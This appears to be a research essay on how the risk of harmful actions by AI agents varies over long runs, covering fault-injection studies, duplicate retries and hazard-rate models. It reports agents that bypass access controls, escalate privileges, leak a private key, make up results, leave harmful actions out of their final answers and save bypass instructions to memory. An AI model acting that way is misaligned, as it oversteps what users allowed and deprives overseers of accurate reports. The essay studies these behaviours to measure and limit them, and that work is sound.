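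In a trial run during set-up, an agent's attempts to obtain a missing web file led to a blocked account, and the researchers removed the website from their targets. For the main experiment, they used their own public profiles as bait, and a later check of network traffic from the affected runs found no unauthorised contact with third parties. The outreach they counted is therefore evidence of what the agents were willing to do, not that strangers received messages.

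Human experts checked the labels without seeing the model's answers. Their early disagreements led the team to rewrite the severity rules and rearrange some categories. In a second round, on 260 behaviours by GPT-5, the experts and the model agreed on 96.5% of behaviour labels and 89.2% of severity ratings. Agreement between models was lower. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled 150 runs that the first model had flagged, it found a meltdown in 82% of them. Because the comparison included only flagged runs, it can reveal false alarms but not harmful runs that both models would have missed.

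### The same tasks without a fault

The researchers also ran the tasks without faults, and in 406 successful runs the same labelling found two low-severity behaviours, one medium and none high. Counting only medium and high severity, as the 64.8% figure does, that is one run in 406. A single case gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, but that is still far below 64.8%.

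Extra length alone can't explain the higher rate of harmful steps in runs with faults. These runs took two to three times as many steps as fault-free runs of the same task in the same harness. Tripling the length of a run with a 0.25% risk would raise the risk to about 0.75%. Runs with faults had 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in runs without faults.

Fault-free work is not always this safe. The Cornell tasks mostly asked agents to read something and left little room for misunderstanding. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests ordinary requests with vaguer limits, such as tidying a folder. An overeager agent might delete the obvious rubbish and then, instead of asking about the rest, also delete an old settings file that holds the only copy of a company's live credentials. The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of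 Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code went beyond its limits in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when that statement was removed. An analyst who attributes every harmful action in such work to faults will overestimate *q*, because some of those actions would have happened anyway.

Among the Cornell runs with a fault, those with a harmful response were longer on average than those without. Jha and colleagues link this to exploration, but harmful steps also add to a run's length, so the correlation does not show whether the length or the harm came first. Codex is an exception. Its harmful runs were shorter on average than its fault-free runs, by 94% on the missing web file and 61% on the rate-limited site. Codex also produced 94 of GPT-5's 110 false or unsupported claims, and an agent can make up a result without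 exploring anything.

Could a harness simply stop an agent that runs on for too long? The researchers worked out what various limits would have done.

| Limit on steps | Harmful runs prevented | Successful fault-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A limit of 10 steps would have come too late to prevent harm in 80% of the harmful runs. The tasks were short, with half of the successful fault-free runs finishing in three steps or fewer. In a run of a thousand calls, a limit on total length would do almost nothing to prevent a harmful response that takes fewer than ten calls.

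### Completed and unreported actions

With GPT-5, agents completed 45% of the behaviours they planned in Claw Code, 53% in Magentic-One, 63% in Codex and 70% in HAL. These figures come from multiplying two shares that the researchers report, the share of planned behaviours that agents attempted and the share of attempts that succeeded. Agents in Codex attempted the smallest share of their planned behaviours, but their attempts succeeded most often.

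These are shares of behaviours, and a run with two behaviours counts as harmful if either succeeds. If each affected run had exactly two, and they succeeded independently, between 45% and 59% of runs with a fault would contain a completed harmful action, depending on the harness. If both always succeeded or failed together, the range would be 29% to 45%. So counting only completed actions probably lowers the 64.8% to somewhere between 30% and 60%. This estimate is rough because it applies GPT-5's success rates to every model.

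Agents left about half of all medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final answers. The share was only slightly lower, at 41%, for behaviours they had completed. This affects the catch probability, because a reviewer who reads only the final answer will miss the omitted actions and learn of the rest only after they are done.

### From a faulty run to a single fault

A rate per faulty run is the share of runs with at least one fault that contain a harmful response, whereas *q* is a rate per fault. The two are equal if every run has exactly one fault, but the difference grows as runs get longer and contain more faults. If an agent has a *q* of 0.05 and each of its runs contains 20 separate faults, about 64% of its runs would include a harmful response, which is almost exactly the Cornell figure.

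Jha and colleagues planted one fault per run, so their figure is close to a rate per fault for the faults they chose. Putting it into the shared formula unchanged would still be a mistake. At a fault rate of 0.02 with no checks, a *q* of 0.648 means that half of all runs contain a harmful response by about the 53rd call, compared with the 693rd for the earlier illustrative value of 0.05.

The biggest problem is that the planted faults never went away. The missing file stayed missing however often the agent looked, and in most scenarios it was the only thing the user had asked for. Many real faults clear on a retry or block one step out of hundreds. The earlier formula for repeated error messages shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a typical Cornell fault produced ten messages. A *q* of 0.648 would then imply a chance of about 10% per message, which would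 also be the *q* of a fault that cleared after one message. If one fault in ten were permanent and the other nine cleared after one message, the average *q* would be about 15%.

The mix of scenarios and the counting rules matter less than one might expect, at least where the published numbers allow a recount.

| What is counted | Rate per faulty run |
|---|---|
| Any medium- or high-severity behaviour, all 1,920 runs | 64.8% |
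| The same, with the seven faults weighted equally | 62.3% |
| Without the scenario that left administrator rights available | 62.2% |
| Without either scenario about file permissions | 60.2% |
| If Gemini's 82% agreement held for all flagged runs | About 53% |
| Completed actions only | Roughly 30% to 60% |
| High severity only | Unknown, but no more than 64.8% |

The administrator rights in this scenario gave agents an easy way to misbehave. In one run, GPT-5.4 could not open a protected file, discovered that it could act as administrator without a password, and printed the computer's settings instead of opening the file. The settings included the value the user wanted and the researchers' private OpenAI key. A well-run company would not leave such rights available. But agents misbehaved nearly as often in other scenarios, so excluding this one lowers the overall rate by less than three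 percentage points.

Jha and colleagues count medium- and high-severity responses together, so their data can't show how often responses are high-severity, the rate that matters most to anyone worried about deleted databases. None of their tasks involved changing live data, either. Their 64.8% figure is therefore much better evidence of how readily agents overstep when something blocks them than of how often they cause serious damage.

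The researchers describe the behaviours they found as a lower bound on what can happen in real use, since they tested only fixed, single errors. That is reasonable for the range of behaviours, but it doesn't make 64.8% a lower bound on *q*, because most everyday faults are probably easier to get past than the ones they planted.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common as OpenAI's models improved, both across generations (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4) and across the three sizes of GPT-5.4. These behaviours were searching the local computer, searching the web, reading local files outside the task, bypassing remote access controls, and weakening the security of connections. They take skill and some inventiveness, so a weaker model may avoid them simply because it doesn't come up with them.

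If the models were in random order, a given behaviour would rise through both sequences only about once in 72 times, so five of the 13 behaviours probably didn't do so by chance. But the behaviours aren't independent, because an agent that searches widely also runs into more barriers. The comparison covers only two harnesses, and the other eight behaviours showed no steady rise. Jha and colleagues say the limited numbers of runs weaken their evidence for a general trend.

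GPT-5 gave some harmful responses at each of the four reasoning effort levels tested, from minimal to maximal. At higher effort, it generally made more attempts to bypass remote access controls, gain extra privileges and weaken connection security.

The small test of Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that a more capable model can do better on the same faults, although 80 runs are too few to say by how much. The test covered four of the seven faults: the missing local file, the protected file, the missing web file and the rate limit. Opus 4.8 responded harmfully in 53 of the 80 runs, or 66%. The models in the main experiment averaged 83% on those four faults, though their overall average was close to 66%. Opus 4.8 also left 32% of its harmful behaviours unreported, compared with about half for the other models.

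Half of those 80 runs used a setting called /goal, which pushes Claude Code to keep working when it would otherwise stop. The setting raised the number of medium- and high-severity behaviours from 39 to 52, while the share that succeeded stayed at two thirds. In one run, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It found that something was blocking a website, noted this and stopped. When the setting prompted it to continue, it got round the block and saved instructions for doing so in memory files that later sessions could read. It told the user about the bypass but not about the saved instructions. The researchers did not test whether a later session would use them, but if one did, a harmful response to one fault could affect runs that never encounter that fault.

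### Repeating an action that may already have happened

Some faults leave the agent unsure whether its action succeeded. Suppose an agent tries to charge a customer's card and the connection drops before a reply arrives. Retrying may charge the customer twice, but if the agent doesn't retry, the charge may never go through. The agent can retry without charging twice if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A common way to make a request idempotent is to send it with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it.

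Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much protection the software around a model can give. Xu collected 96 responses from two models on 24 invented cases, then replayed them unchanged through several versions of this software while injecting ten classes of fault, such as crashes and lost replies. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. The full version of the software recorded each action before sending it, gave it a fixed identity that the target could recognise, and checked with the target after a crash. Three simpler versions did none of these things.

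In 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, each simpler version repeated the action 117 times and the full version never did. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, each simpler version repeated it 66 times in 100 trials, and the full version again never did. The counts were the same on both platforms.

The 66% measures something different from the Cornell figure it resembles. The simpler versions always sent the request again, so the outcome depended entirely on the operation. They duplicated every alert and ticket update but no changes to a case's status, because the target accepted a status change only if the case was still in its earlier state. The 66% is therefore just the share of trials that used an unprotected operation. Alerts alone made up 32% of the trials, and a repeated ticket update may do no harm, since the ticket can end up with the same contents. The experiment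 measures the harness and the target, not the agent's judgement, because no model made any decisions in these trials.

The system could also prevent duplicates without establishing what had happened. When Xu switched off only the post-crash check with the target, no actions were repeated, but the harness could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 crash trials where the action had already taken effect. The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it could not save its evidence.

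*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models as live agents in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Li attached each fault to one chosen request, so the results are close to rates per fault. When the agent could look up whether its request had gone through, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, and weaker models did so in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. The agents reported success in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

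Li proves that better judgement can't fully solve the delayed case. An agent that always finishes the job when the first request has truly failed must eventually send the request again. If the first request is instead delayed past that point, the agent will have seen exactly the same things, so it will also resend, and the action will happen twice. The agent can avoid repeating the action only by waiting past a known maximum delay, handing the decision to somebody else, leaving the job unfinished, or using a key.

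Models still differ widely in the delayed case. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites results from Li in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created duplicates in 65% of runs and its GPT-6 Astra in 25%. Liu and colleagues found that small changes in wording can matter. They gave a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a valid key and a second key that offered no protection. When they labelled the second key "Alternative key string", Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 decisions. When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried safely in only 10 of 40, retried with the useless key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two larger models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

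In Li's experiment, tool design made the biggest difference for faults that checking could not resolve. When every request that changed something accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

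## The view that every hour of work carries the same risk

The simplest view of long runs is that an agent's thousandth tool call is as risky as its tenth, so a long run is more dangerous only because it contains more calls. The main argument for a constant rate comes from *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), in which the Oxford philosopher Ord reanalysed METR's data on how often agents finish software tasks of different lengths. Ord was explaining failed tasks, so applying the idea to harm takes an extra assumption, for which there is much less evidence.

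### From subtasks to a half-life

Suppose a task consists of *n* subtasks of equal length. The agent has the same chance *s* of completing each one, the outcomes are independent, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The agent's chance of completing the task is then *s*ⁿ. An agent that completes 90% of ten-minute subtasks would complete 53% of one-hour tasks and 28% of two-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success because the agent must complete both halves, and each is as hard as the original task.

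Tasks don't have to divide this neatly. Ord's argument needs only that the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends on its total length, however one cuts it up. A 60-minute task then carries the same risk as six 10-minute pieces, or as one 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, this means that *S*(*a* + *b*) = *S*(*a*) × *S*(*b*), and the only declining curves with that property are exponential:

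$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *λ* is the hazard rate for task failure and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Like a radioactive atom that hasn't yet decayed, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is no closer to failure than when it started, and it still has a 50% chance of getting through the next *T*₅₀ of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it should succeed on about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two such days in a row.

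Agents fix some of their mistakes, but this is compatible with the rule that every subtask must succeed, because the hazard rate counts only the mistakes that an agent never repairs. Better recovery could therefore lower the rate and still leave it constant throughout a task. There is some evidence of better recovery in METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), where repeating a failed action explained 12 of 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by the later o1.

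### Horizons at higher reliability

Setting the success rate to *p* and solving for the length gives the longest task that an agent can finish that reliably:

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

If every hour of work carries the same risk, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, or about a third. As a rough check, three stretches at 80% each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The horizon is much shorter still for higher success rates.

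| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 59-minute half-life | Wait, at a 7-month doubling time (Ord's 2025 estimate) | Wait, at a 131-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | about 1 year | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | about 2 years | 1 year |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | about 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds | about 6 years | 3.4 years |

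(The preprint of Ord's paper gives 1/70 for 99.9% as well, which is a misprint.)

Each wait is the time from when an agent first completes tasks of a given length half the time to when a later agent completes them at the higher rate. Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which takes 3.3 doublings to make up. Ord's estimates are out of date because they used the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025. The last column uses METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. At the 3.6 months reported for METR's November 2026 update, each extra nine would take about one year, instead of two years at the seven-month rate.

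Nobody has measured the figures in the bottom rows of the table. They are extrapolated from success rates closer to 50%, and they depend on the curve having exactly this shape. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons at 95% or above. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

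### One long run or many short ones

Applying this view to harm means assuming that new faults arrive at a steady rate per call and that neither the agent's response to them nor the checks on its work change during a run. The rate of uncaught harmful responses, *h*, is then the same for every call, so the risk does not depend on where one run ends and the next begins.

In the earlier example of a company that needs 5,000 calls of work, each run of 50 calls looks safe, with a risk of about 5%. But across all 100 runs, the chance of at least one uncaught harmful response is 99%, the same as for a single run of 5,000 calls. On this view, limiting run length reduces harm only if it also reduces the total amount of work. If some kinds of work are riskier than others, the total risk also depends on how many calls go to each kind.

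Splitting up work does improve task success. An agent with a half-life of ten hours has a 50% chance of finishing a single ten-hour task. Given ten separate one-hour tasks, it has a 93% chance on each and will usually finish nine or ten of them, since a failure on one doesn't affect the others. Not all work can be split like this. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Under constant risk, splitting up the work would raise completion rates but leave the expected number of harmful responses unchanged, so a manager who saw the higher completion rates might wrongly conclude that the agent had also become safer.

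In practice, splitting the work into short runs could slightly raise or lower the expected number of harmful responses. If each of the hundred short runs needed ten extra calls to log in and find its files, the work would take 6,000 calls, and the expected number would rise from five to six. Having a person review the work between runs would lower the risk, but so would having that person review a long run every 50 calls.

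The assumption of constant risk is plausible for the faults themselves, since a server outage or a moved file usually has nothing to do with how long an agent has been working. METR's data provide little evidence that harmful responses to those faults also occur at a constant rate. Kwa and colleagues note that the environments in their tasks mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, and that single mistakes are penalized in very few of the tasks. Outages, expiring logins and irreversible deletions are therefore probably rare in the data. Of the 32 failed o1 runs they classified, 16 failed because the agent gave up or submitted its answer too early, 7 because of faulty reasoning and 6 because of poor planning. Failures like these could occur at a constant rate while the rate of harmful responses rose or fell.

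Ord's rate is per minute of human time, but an agent meets most faults when it makes tool calls. A task that takes a person twice as long may not take an agent twice as many calls, so risk per call might vary even if risk per human hour is constant.

### How well the half-life fits

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. The exponential curves fitted better than METR's own curves for some agents and worse for others, and about as well overall. METR's curve has two adjustable parameters for each agent and the exponential has one, so a similar fit favours the exponential. However, Ord compared the curves by eye and called for a formal comparison.

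The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons provides a more specific test, since the half-life model predicts that it will be 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, further from the predicted factor of three. But the ratio depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to the same model, a ratio of 0.2 would become about 0.6. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans probably also make the measured ratio too small. The test is therefore too weak to confirm or rule out a constant rate.

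The best independent support comes from mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used attempts at 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming. They measured each problem's length by the times of the five fastest human solvers. For each of 22 model configurations, they sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted a half-life curve that had to start at 100% success. The median R², which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.92, and GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994. The curve fitted a few models badly, including GPT-5.1, which had an R² of 0.47.

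The fit uses only six points, and Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which a model solved nothing, so it is least informative about the hardest problems. They also point out that these problems usually depend on finding one key idea, after which little can go wrong. This is a little awkward for Ord's explanation, because the curve fits well even though the tasks don't much resemble a long chain of subtasks.

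Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly, using artificial tasks such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. Exponential decay fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Under exponential decay, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, but this rule predicted poorly on the links task, the only one in which agents chose their own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16, where the rule predicts 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where the rule predicts 45%. Accuracy per step also declined over long runs. The models were mostly small or old by late 2026, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that success fell faster than the rule predicts.

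Even if constant hourly risk fits the data well, the cause remains uncertain. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, argues that treating length as a difficulty rating explains METR's data about as well. As with chess ratings, the agent and the task each have a score, and the chance of success depends on the ratio between them. In the simplest version, the agent's score is its 50% horizon and the task's score is the time it takes a human, so the chance of success is *T*₅₀/(*T*₅₀ + *t*). The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and success at twice the 50% horizon is 33%, compared with 25% under constant risk. On this reading, long tasks fail more often because they are harder, not necessarily because risk builds up with each minute. The difference matters for harm because adding easy work to a run would then add little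 or no risk of failure, but each extra call could still meet a fault.

Measuring tasks by how long they take a human doesn't make the risk per minute constant either. If it were constant, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of half-hour ones. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely changes across that range, so the rate can't be constant there, even if it is on longer tasks.

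### Ord's early warnings

Ord's original paper contained two reasons to doubt that the risk is constant. The first was that the success rate of METR's human professionals fell more slowly than a constant risk predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant risk would give 25% at 3 hours, 12.5% at 6 and about 6% at 12, but at 12 hours they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the group mixed stronger and weaker workers. However, Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low, because the way they paid people encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early on tasks they might not finish.

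The other warning was that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide a constant hazard rate. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Overall success on two-hour tasks is 55%. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, success on four-hour tasks would be 55% squared, or 30%. It is actually 38%, because most of the successes at four hours come from the easier tasks. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) has since worked this problem out formally.

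Mittal's projections may show the same effect. They start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and put success at 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. A constant 0.61 would give 2% for 8 steps and practically zero for 100. The published numbers would make sense if they were averages over many models and tasks, with a few nearly perfect combinations of model and task raising the average, although Mittal does not describe them that way.

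Ord presented the constant rate as a rough starting point that better data might overturn. After a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate of task failure probably falls during a task.

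## The view that risk falls as a run goes on

If the hazard rate falls during a run, an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. The main evidence for this view is Hamilton's (2026) reanalysis of METR's task data, published in January as *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. Peto's paradox is a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives much longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models had also become better at correcting their errors.

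### The Weibull curve

Hamilton replaced the half-life model with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that tend to break when new:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The scale *s* stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape parameter *k* sets how the hazard rate changes as a task goes on. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the half-life model again. The rate rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for an ageing car part, and falls if *k* is below 1, as human mortality does after infancy.

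The hazard rate is proportional to *t* raised to the power *k* − 1, so when *k* is below 1, the rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With *k* at 0.6, the rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of the rate after one hour, and it does not fall by the same proportion again until hour 100. With *k* at 0.9, the rate at ten hours is 79% of the rate at one hour.

### What the fits found

Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model in the data and for METR's human professionals. Leading models had values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and humans about 0.37. Ord gave up the constant rate because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord didn't treat the better fit as decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

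Larger models did not have lower values of *k*, but Hamilton warns against reading too much into this, because the weaker models failed so early that their values of *k* are unreliable. Ord adds that *k* changed little as models improved over the years, and puts the typical value at about 0.6. Progress came from a longer scale *s*, which lowers the hazard rate by the same proportion at every point in a task. With *k* at 0.6, doubling the 50% horizon requires cutting the hazard rate by about a third, whereas a constant rate would have to be halved.

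Claude Opus 4.5 shows how noisy the estimates are. It had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, as a low *k* would produce, so Ord expected its *k* to be close to the human value. Instead, its fitted *k* was like other models' and its fitted scale was like humans'. Ord was puzzled and suspected there was too little data on any one model.

The human value is doubtful for a different reason. Kwa and colleagues think METR's payment scheme made the success rate at 1.5 hours artificially low. If so, the true human curve is steeper, and its *k* is closer to those of the AI models. The current value does agree with METR's result for longer tasks. With *k* at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, people should succeed on 22% of 12-hour tasks, and METR found just over 20%. (A constant rate would give 0.4%, since 12 hours is eight half-lives.)

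### Success on shorter and longer tasks

To compare values of *k* fairly, it helps to hold the 50% horizon fixed. The curve can then be written as

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

At twice the horizon, with *k* at 0.6, the exponent is 2 to the power 0.6, or 1.52, and one half raised to that exponent is 35%.

| | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
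| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/110 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate therefore means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones than a constant rate would. If *k* is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes under a constant rate. If horizons double every 131 days, going from 50% to 99% success on a given task would take 3.7 years, compared with 2.2 under a constant rate.

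The published 80% horizons are consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* between 0.63 and 0.82. But both calculations use the same runs, and errors in the human times would lower *k* in both, so this isn't independent support.

### Why harm might come early

All these fits count unfinished tasks, and nobody has fitted a Weibull curve to harmful responses over long runs. The argument that harm also becomes rarer as a run goes on therefore depends on what might cause the decline.

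One possible cause is that agents find most of the obstacles early. A workspace contains a limited number of missing files and wrong permissions, and an agent that opens its files and logs in to its services at the start will run into many of them then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten such obstacles and that each call has a 1% chance of hitting any given remaining one. The fault rate starts at 0.1 per call, falls to 0.037 after 100 calls and is about 0.005 after 300. Outages and expiring logins keep occurring throughout the run, so the total fault rate would level off above zero. It would also jump whenever the agent entered an unfamiliar system.

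Failed runs do seem to go wrong early. In 88 failed runs by teams of agents, Wang and colleagues placed the original error at a median of 18% of the way through. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in such teams, found decisive errors heavily concentrated in the early steps of two hand-built systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. In Captain-Agent, which assembles its teams automatically, the errors were spread throughout the runs.

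These positions are weak evidence about harm. Most of the errors that Wang and colleagues located were the agents' own, not reactions to environmental faults. Measuring position as a share of the run also makes an error look early if the agent continues long after it, as happened with the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Labels of this kind may not mark the moment when a run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding tasks in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted an agent many times from points along 47 of its failed runs and counted how often it recovered. They also asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each run. The median position of the marked mistake ranged from 23% to 47% of the way through a run, depending on the judge, and the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at about two thirds of the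 marked steps.

Only the Cornell experiment directly timed harm, and most of its harmful runs became harmful within ten steps. But Jha and colleagues had the obstacle in place from the start, so these timings show how quickly agents overstep after meeting a fault, not whether a fault at step 500 would be less dangerous than one at step 5.

Learning could lower the response probability too. After an hour in a codebase, an agent may know which server is which and what its credentials are for, and so be less likely to misread an access error. But agents don't always use what they have seen. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7. The sample contains no successful runs, so it leaves out the cases where learning worked best.

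The hazard rate can also fall without any agent becoming safer, because the riskiest runs drop out first, as in Ord's mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are in badly secured workspaces, where the chance of harm is 50% an hour, and the other 800 are in well-secured ones, where it is 1%. Harm occurs in 10.8% of runs in the first hour, 6.5% of the remaining runs in the second and 3.9% in the third, although the risk in each workspace never changes. The rate falls like this only if harm ends the run or the analyst stops counting a run after its first harmful response. If nobody notices the harm and the agents carry on, about 108 runs will do harm every hour.

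Tasks differ enough in difficulty for dropping out to matter. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the main agent solved 77 of 150 coding tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. METR's data also mix easy and hard tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that fits like Hamilton's cannot establish a decline within a task.

### Splitting work among fresh agents

If every new agent starts with a high hazard rate, dividing a job among fresh agents repeats the riskiest phase. With a Weibull curve, cutting a task into *n* equal parts multiplies the total hazard by *n* to the power 1 − *k*, which is 2.5 for ten parts and a *k* of 0.6. A task that one agent would finish half the time would succeed only 18% of the time if all ten parts had to work. Under a constant hazard rate, splitting the task would not change its chance of success.

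By the same arithmetic, splitting work into short runs would increase harm, contrary to a common intuition about safety. In the earlier example of 5,000 calls of work, a hundred runs of 50 calls produce five harmful responses on average. If each short run stayed that risky but *k* were 0.6, a single run of 5,000 calls would produce an average of 0.8, about a sixth as many.

Whether this would happen in practice depends on why the rate falls. If it falls because the agent learns its surroundings, a fresh agent loses that knowledge unless it inherits good notes. If it falls because the agent has repaired the broken permissions, the repairs remain, so the next agent faces less danger. If it falls only because risky runs drop out, splitting the work doesn't change the risk, because the rate in each workspace was constant.

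Delegating work also carries a risk. In 20% of the failed CaptainAgent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the failure began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. None of the failed Magentic-One runs began that way. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and nobody ran the same tasks for comparison without dividing them among agents.

Shen and colleagues found that restarting a run can help. They calculated the effect of a controller that abandons a run once a new attempt, limited to the remaining steps, is more likely to succeed than continuing. Expected success rose from 44% to 57%, and they confirmed the advantage with real restarts. But restarting at the point where an AI judge saw the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points.

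This is compatible with a falling hazard rate. The hazard rate describes runs in which nothing has yet gone fatally wrong, and a supervisor usually can't tell which runs those are. An agent can keep working long after its task is lost, and replacing that agent doesn't reduce reliability. The experiment restarted whole tasks, so it doesn't settle whether dividing a healthy run among several agents would hurt. It also measured only whether the code worked, and although a fresh attempt can repair bad code in a test environment, it can't restore a deleted database.

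### Disagreement at high reliability

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton compared them using a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Each curve scored better for seven models, and a combined analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the two again did similarly well. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which agrees with Hamilton's finding that the shape varies little between models.

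The two curves are nearly the same at moderate success rates but differ at high ones. According to Ord, the log-logistic curve puts the 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull does. The size of the gap depends on how the curves are fitted. If both have the same 50% horizon and the same slope at that point, and *k* is 0.6, the log-logistic 99% horizon is 1/251 of the 50% horizon, about five times the Weibull figure. Ord considers the Weibull a slightly more plausible description of how agents fail, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

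Failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the shape of the curve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the curve could be much steeper. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few careless failures could likewise make a constant rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate but also fails 2% of tasks at the outset, whatever their length. A Weibull curve drawn through its success rates at one half-life and at a hundredth of a half-life would have a *k* of 0.71, well within Hamilton's range. If those early failures are crashes or misread instructions that harm nobody, the low *k* is not evidence about the risk of harm.

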